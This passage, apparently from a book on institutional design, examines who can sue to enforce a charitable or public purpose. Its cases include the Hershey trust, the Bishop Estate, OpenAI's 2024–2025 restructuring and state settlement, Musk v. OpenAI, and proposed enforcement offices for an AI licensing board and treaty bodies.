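Voting rules and expiry dates protect a purpose only if somebody can go to court when officials ignore them. The beneficiaries of a private trust can sue, but a purpose such as relieving poverty or making AI benefit humanity has no comparable beneficiaries. When officials stray from it, millions of people each lose a little, and most never find out. Judges turn away nearly all of those who do, because they lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular case. The law therefore has to give someone the job of enforcing the purpose, and none of the usual candidates is ideal.

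| Enforcer | Right to go to court | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Can sue over any charity in the state | Small staff; depends on voters or a governor |
| Living donor | Traditionally none; many American states now allow it for charitable trusts | May have a grudge or a business interest |
| Donor's heirs | Mainly to claim the property if the gift fails | Gain if the purpose fails |
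| Members | Can often sue on the charity's behalf | Many charities have none |
| Appointed protector | Whatever the trust deed or statute grants | Often owes the post to the founder or trustees |
| Court | Rarely starts a case itself | Depends on the evidence the parties bring |
| Legislature | Needs none, since it can investigate and change the law | Has little time for any one body |
| The public | Usually none without the attorney general's permission | Cannot see the records |

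Judges traditionally didn't let donors sue over how their gifts were used, because the donors had given the property away. The Carl J. Herzog Foundation had paid for scholarships in nursing and similar subjects at the University of Bridgeport, which then closed its nursing school. The foundation claimed that its money had gone into general funds. In 1997 Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled that the foundation couldn't sue, because it hadn't reserved the right to do so when it made the gift. The Uniform Trust Code has since given that right to anyone who founds a charitable trust, but suing is expensive. The Robertson family fought Princeton University for six years over their parents' gift for training public servants, and Princeton paid $40 million towards the family's legal costs when they settled in 2008.

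Members can be a better check, if a charity has them and admits the right people. An English judge held in 2001 that the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, could turn away people it suspected of joining to reverse its opposition to hunting. That power protects the purpose from infiltrators, but managers could also use it to keep out people who think the charity has strayed from its purpose.

### The attorney general and the sale of Hershey

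Attorneys general have the broadest right to sue but few staff to help them use it. A 2016 survey by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute counted about 355 full-time posts for overseeing charities in the United States, and nearly a third of attorney general offices had less than one. Most American attorneys general are also elected, and many hope to become governor.

In 2002, the trustees of the Milton Hershey School, which the founder of the Hershey chocolate company had endowed for orphans, decided to sell the school's controlling stake in the company. More than half of the school's money was in that one company, so the trustees had a good reason to spread the risk. The trustees said the staff of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had encouraged them to do so. But people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs, and Fisher was running for governor. He asked a local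 court to stop the sale, and the judge issued a temporary order in September. The trustees then voted down an offer of about $12.5 billion from Wrigley, the chewing gum company.

Fisher was meant to represent the school's beneficiaries, who were poor children, but he protected the town's workers, who could vote for him. His defenders could say that Milton Hershey had built the town and cared about it. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff used share price movements to estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including roughly $850 million of the trust's. Hershey's shares later rose far above Wrigley's offer, but nobody could have known that in 2002, and the rise doesn't make it prudent to have kept so much of the trust's money in one company.

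In 2002 Fisher's office also negotiated reforms to how the school was run, but the following year it agreed to loosen them. The school's alumni association sued to restore the original terms. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the association had no standing, so only the office that had agreed to the change could object to it.

An enforcer can also lose the job for doing it well. Margery Bronster, Hawaii's attorney general, investigated the trustees of the Bishop Estate, a vast charitable trust for Hawaiian children. The trustees had powerful friends and paid themselves about $900,000 a year each. In 1999 the state senate refused to confirm Bronster for another term. A judge removed the trustees a few days later.

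### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to enforce a much broader purpose when OpenAI decided to restructure. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of every nonprofit incorporated in the state. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

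After 2015, OpenAI changed the purpose in its certificate of incorporation to "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by doing or funding AI research. The certificate still ruled out private gain. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by former OpenAI employees, lawyers and AI experts, pointed out that this purpose makes building AGI a means to benefiting humanity. In its charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it if that rival comes close to building AGI first.

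In 2019, OpenAI had raised about $130 million in donations, and its board concluded that it needed billions. The board created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit would manage. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Investors signed agreements putting the mission ahead of their returns, and OpenAI told them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those directors couldn't vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The nonprofit would also decide what to do with AGI once it existed.

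In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to undo most of this. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the stockholders' interests. It would run its own operations, and the nonprofit would hold a minority stake and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. Delaware had begun a review that October, after the first news of a conversion. By January 2025 California was asking how OpenAI would transfer its charitable assets, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

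Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, argued that the plan would abandon the charity's purpose, so OpenAI would have to satisfy the cy-près test. Making AGI safe for everyone had not become unlawful, impossible or wasteful, so OpenAI's best chance was to argue that it had become impracticable because investors wouldn't fund AGI while a nonprofit was in charge. She answered that the purpose had never been to build AGI first. A nonprofit could still pursue that purpose more slowly, and many AI experts thought that caution was the point of the structure.

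Investors helped create the pressure on OpenAI to restructure. In April 2025 it raised $40 billion on terms that could oblige it to return $20 billion if it hadn't restructured by the end of the year. The donors who wanted the Barnes gallery moved to Philadelphia had similarly made their money conditional on the move.

Chan Loui understood OpenAI to be arguing that only the nonprofit's activities would change, because it would still benefit humanity by spending its share of the profits. She thought this argument might work for a charity with a general purpose, but not for one whose main activity was to control how OpenAI developed AGI. The certificate supports OpenAI slightly more than she allows, since it mentions funding research but not controlling a company. But grants for hospitals and schools would do almost nothing to determine whether AGI benefits everyone, so the plan looks like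 a change of purpose even on a generous reading.

### The retreat of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, credits "engagement and prompting" by her and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. The investors' year-end deadline probably helped them. OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if it missed the deadline, and a lawsuit by either state could have delayed the restructuring past it.

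Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers answered a petition that nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had sent to Bonta. Their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) denied that OpenAI planned to convert its nonprofit or end the nonprofit's control. This was true by then, but the petitioners had written on 9 April, when OpenAI's public plan was still the one from December, and their description of that plan was broadly right.

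The lawyers also argued that the charity had never diverted its assets, because these consisted mainly of its financial interest in the business. But Not For Private Gain wrote in April that no amount of money would serve the purpose better than control of a leading AI company. Much of the dispute is therefore about what the charity owns. A fair valuation protects the charity if it owns shares, but no price makes up for losing the power to stop an unsafe model if that power is its most valuable possession.

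The meaning of "control" was still vague. Not For Private Gain (2025) objected in May that a shareholder who elects directors has far less power than a manager. The directors would have to weigh profit against the mission no matter who elected them, and if they got the balance wrong, the attorneys general could take action only against the nonprofit's board. Stockholders with large holdings can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, but in more than a decade no one was reported to have done so.

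### What the two states obtained

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in October 2025 that they wouldn't object to OpenAI's revised restructuring plan. Under the plan, the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. The nonprofit keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk standards. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors. Within a year, the nonprofit had to have a second director who wasn't on the company's board.

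The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the attorney general more ways to supervise the company and the nonprofit. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a weakening of the nonprofit's special shares. It must also pay for the experts the attorney general hires to review any of these changes.

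The same notice applies if OpenAI wants to move its headquarters out of California, and the agreement's first term is about keeping the headquarters there. Humanity has no obvious interest in where OpenAI is based. As with Hershey, an official who represents the beneficiaries also had local voters in mind.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the new structure with the old one and with the December 2024 plan.

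| Safeguard | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit control | Manages the business | None | Approves safety decisions; appoints directors and can remove them |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes | No | Covers the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
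| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to help a safer rival | Yes | No by default | Yes, but not in the company's certificate |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold |

The campaigners called this a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. That seems fair, but the financial row is hard to judge from the percentages alone. In a simplified case, investors hold a claim capped at $100 billion and there are no other shareholders. If the business is worth $100 billion, the nonprofit gets nothing under the caps and $26 billion with a 26% stake. If it is worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $900 billion under the caps and $260 billion with the stake.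 OpenAI's change therefore gives the nonprofit more in an ordinary success but less in an extraordinary one, which is the outcome its founders had worried about. The extra shares make up for some of this, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many there would be. The nonprofit gets them only if the value rises tenfold within 15 years, which gives its directors a reason to favour speed.

The power to appoint directors is also weaker than it looks. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any year by a two-thirds vote. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. California requires these directors to take yearly training on whose interests they must serve, but the company's own compliance chief helps provide it. The nonprofit's board can also give up the special shares that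 give it control.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI's business was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on it. The nonprofit's board did try once, when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but the staff forced it to take him back within days. That reversal is stronger support for Weissman's conclusion than the evidence he gave.

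### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI in federal court, claiming that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that the defendants had breached it. He failed to get a court order stopping the restructuring in advance (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). He and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, also asked California for relator status, which lets a private person sue on the public's behalf with the attorney general's permission. The state refused in April 2025 (OpenAI's court filing *Statement of Recent Decision*, 2025) and declined to reconsider in June (MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*, 2025), so Musk went to trial in 2026 as a donor with a personal claim.

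Musk had three years to sue, so the jury could find his claim timely only if he had neither known nor had reason to know of the breach before August 2021. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), OpenAI pointed to 2019, when it set up the for-profit company, and noted that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017. Musk said that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its profit caps. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to settle the question herself because it was a dispute about facts.

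After three weeks of evidence, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims the same day, 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding. The jurors answered only the questions about whether Musk had sued in time, so the court never decided whether his gifts had created a trust or whether Altman and Brockman had breached it.

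Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. If the judges take up the appeal, they will probably consider a narrow question, such as when a reasonable donor should have understood that OpenAI had changed (University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*). Neither Delaware nor California appears to have gone to court against OpenAI since October 2025.

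OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said that Musk had held back his claims as a weapon against a competitor. Musk owned a rival AI company and had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit in February 2025, so he stood to gain from its difficulties much as Jackson's heirs did from the end of his trust. His claim could still be right, and he was one of very few people with the money to bring it. The trial also produced evidence that no regulator had published, including a journal in which Brockman had called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. But a judge could reasonably hesitate to let a rival decide when and how a charity must defend its purpose.

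### Time limits, secrecy and small steps

Lawsuits have time limits because witnesses forget and people build businesses on arrangements that nobody challenged. But these limits are designed for breaches that happen on a particular day, and OpenAI moved away from its original form over several years. In 2019 it could say that the nonprofit still managed everything. A donor who sued then would have had little harm to show, but waiting until the harm was obvious risked missing the deadline.

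The Licensing Board could escape its enforcers in the same way. Suppose it raises its threshold by 25% every year, and challengers have three years to sue over each increase. After ten years, the threshold is more than nine times its original level. Someone who sues then can no longer challenge the first seven increases, so even if she overturns all the others, the threshold will still be 4.8 times the original.

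California partly solves the problem of time limits by giving its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust. A statute could go further by ruling out damages for old decisions but letting an enforcer ask a judge at any time to compare the Board's present practice with its purpose and order the Board to change that practice.

Secrecy makes it even harder to time a lawsuit. The time limit usually starts when a claimant knew, or should have known, what had happened, so it starts at once if a step is announced openly, but nobody can sue over a step that stays hidden. OpenAI announced its 2019 structure publicly, which later helped its defence. A board resolution of September 2024 defines the Safety and Security Committee's powers, but it was still unpublished when the restructuring closed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the committee was using all of them. Not For Private Gain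 wanted the attorneys general to demand that each important safety decision be recorded in writing when it was made. That would be more useful than a yearly report, because officials who explain a decision afterwards can choose the reasons that sound best.

Jennings needed more than a year, outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser to review one restructuring. Under California's terms, the state might get 21 days to examine the next one. That period starts only when the notice is complete, and the attorney general can ask for more information. But the notice doesn't give the state a veto, so the state would have to be ready to sue a company that was worth $852 billion at the time of the verdict, according to OPB.

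Having the nonprofit pay for the state's experts is a good idea, since the attorney general chooses them and OpenAI can't switch to others. But the nonprofit pays only for reviews of the listed transactions. If the safety committee became less demanding each year, nothing would trigger a notice, and Bonta's successors would have to detect the change with their own staff. They could also agree with OpenAI to end the memorandum without asking anyone else, much as Fisher's office loosened its agreement with the Hershey school.

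### Enforcers for public and treaty bodies

The Licensing Board isn't a charity, so the attorney general would have no special duty to police its purpose. Courts can review what public agencies do, but those with standing to sue are mostly the people an agency regulates. A developer who loses a licence can challenge the decision immediately, but a member of the public usually can't challenge a wrongly granted licence, because they can't show an injury different from everyone else's. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American judges have also presumed that they shouldn't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Over time the Board's members would learn that they get sued for being strict but not for being lenient, which would push the Board strongly away from its purpose even if every judge is fair.

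Legislators can correct some of this by writing duties that leave the institution no choice. The US Clean Air Act lets citizens sue the environmental regulator for failing to do something the law requires. That kind of lawsuit would suit a duty such as "the Board shall inspect every licensed data centre once a year", but "the Board shall prevent catastrophic harm" would give a judge nothing definite to order. Citizens may still have to show some injury of their own, and they can enforce only the duties that legislators thought to write down.

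To cover the rest, the founders could create a small, permanent enforcement office with access to the Board's inspection records, a budget that the Board can't cut, and the right to sue the Board for abandoning its purpose. American inspectors general have access to their agencies' records but no right to sue the agencies. They also depend on the president, who dismissed about seventeen of them in January 2025. The head of the office should therefore serve a fixed term, and someone other than the minister who appoints the Board should choose her. She might still become too friendly with the Board, so it would help to let a second party, such as an opposition group in the legislature, sue as well.

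Treaty bodies are harder to take to court, because international organisations generally have immunity from national lawsuits. Their member states are the natural enforcers, but they may keep quiet to protect a trade deal or an alliance. The World Bank adopted a partial solution in 1993, when it set up an Inspection Panel after protests over a dam it was financing in India. People harmed by a Bank project can complain to the panel that the Bank broke its own rules. The panel investigates and reports to the Bank's directors, but it can't order them to act.

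The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose could have a similar panel, open to complaints from any member state and from the technical body's inspectors. The United States and China could still veto a remedy. But if the inspectors had stopped visiting data centres, the other members would learn this from the panel's published finding and could decide whether to keep following limits that nobody was checking.
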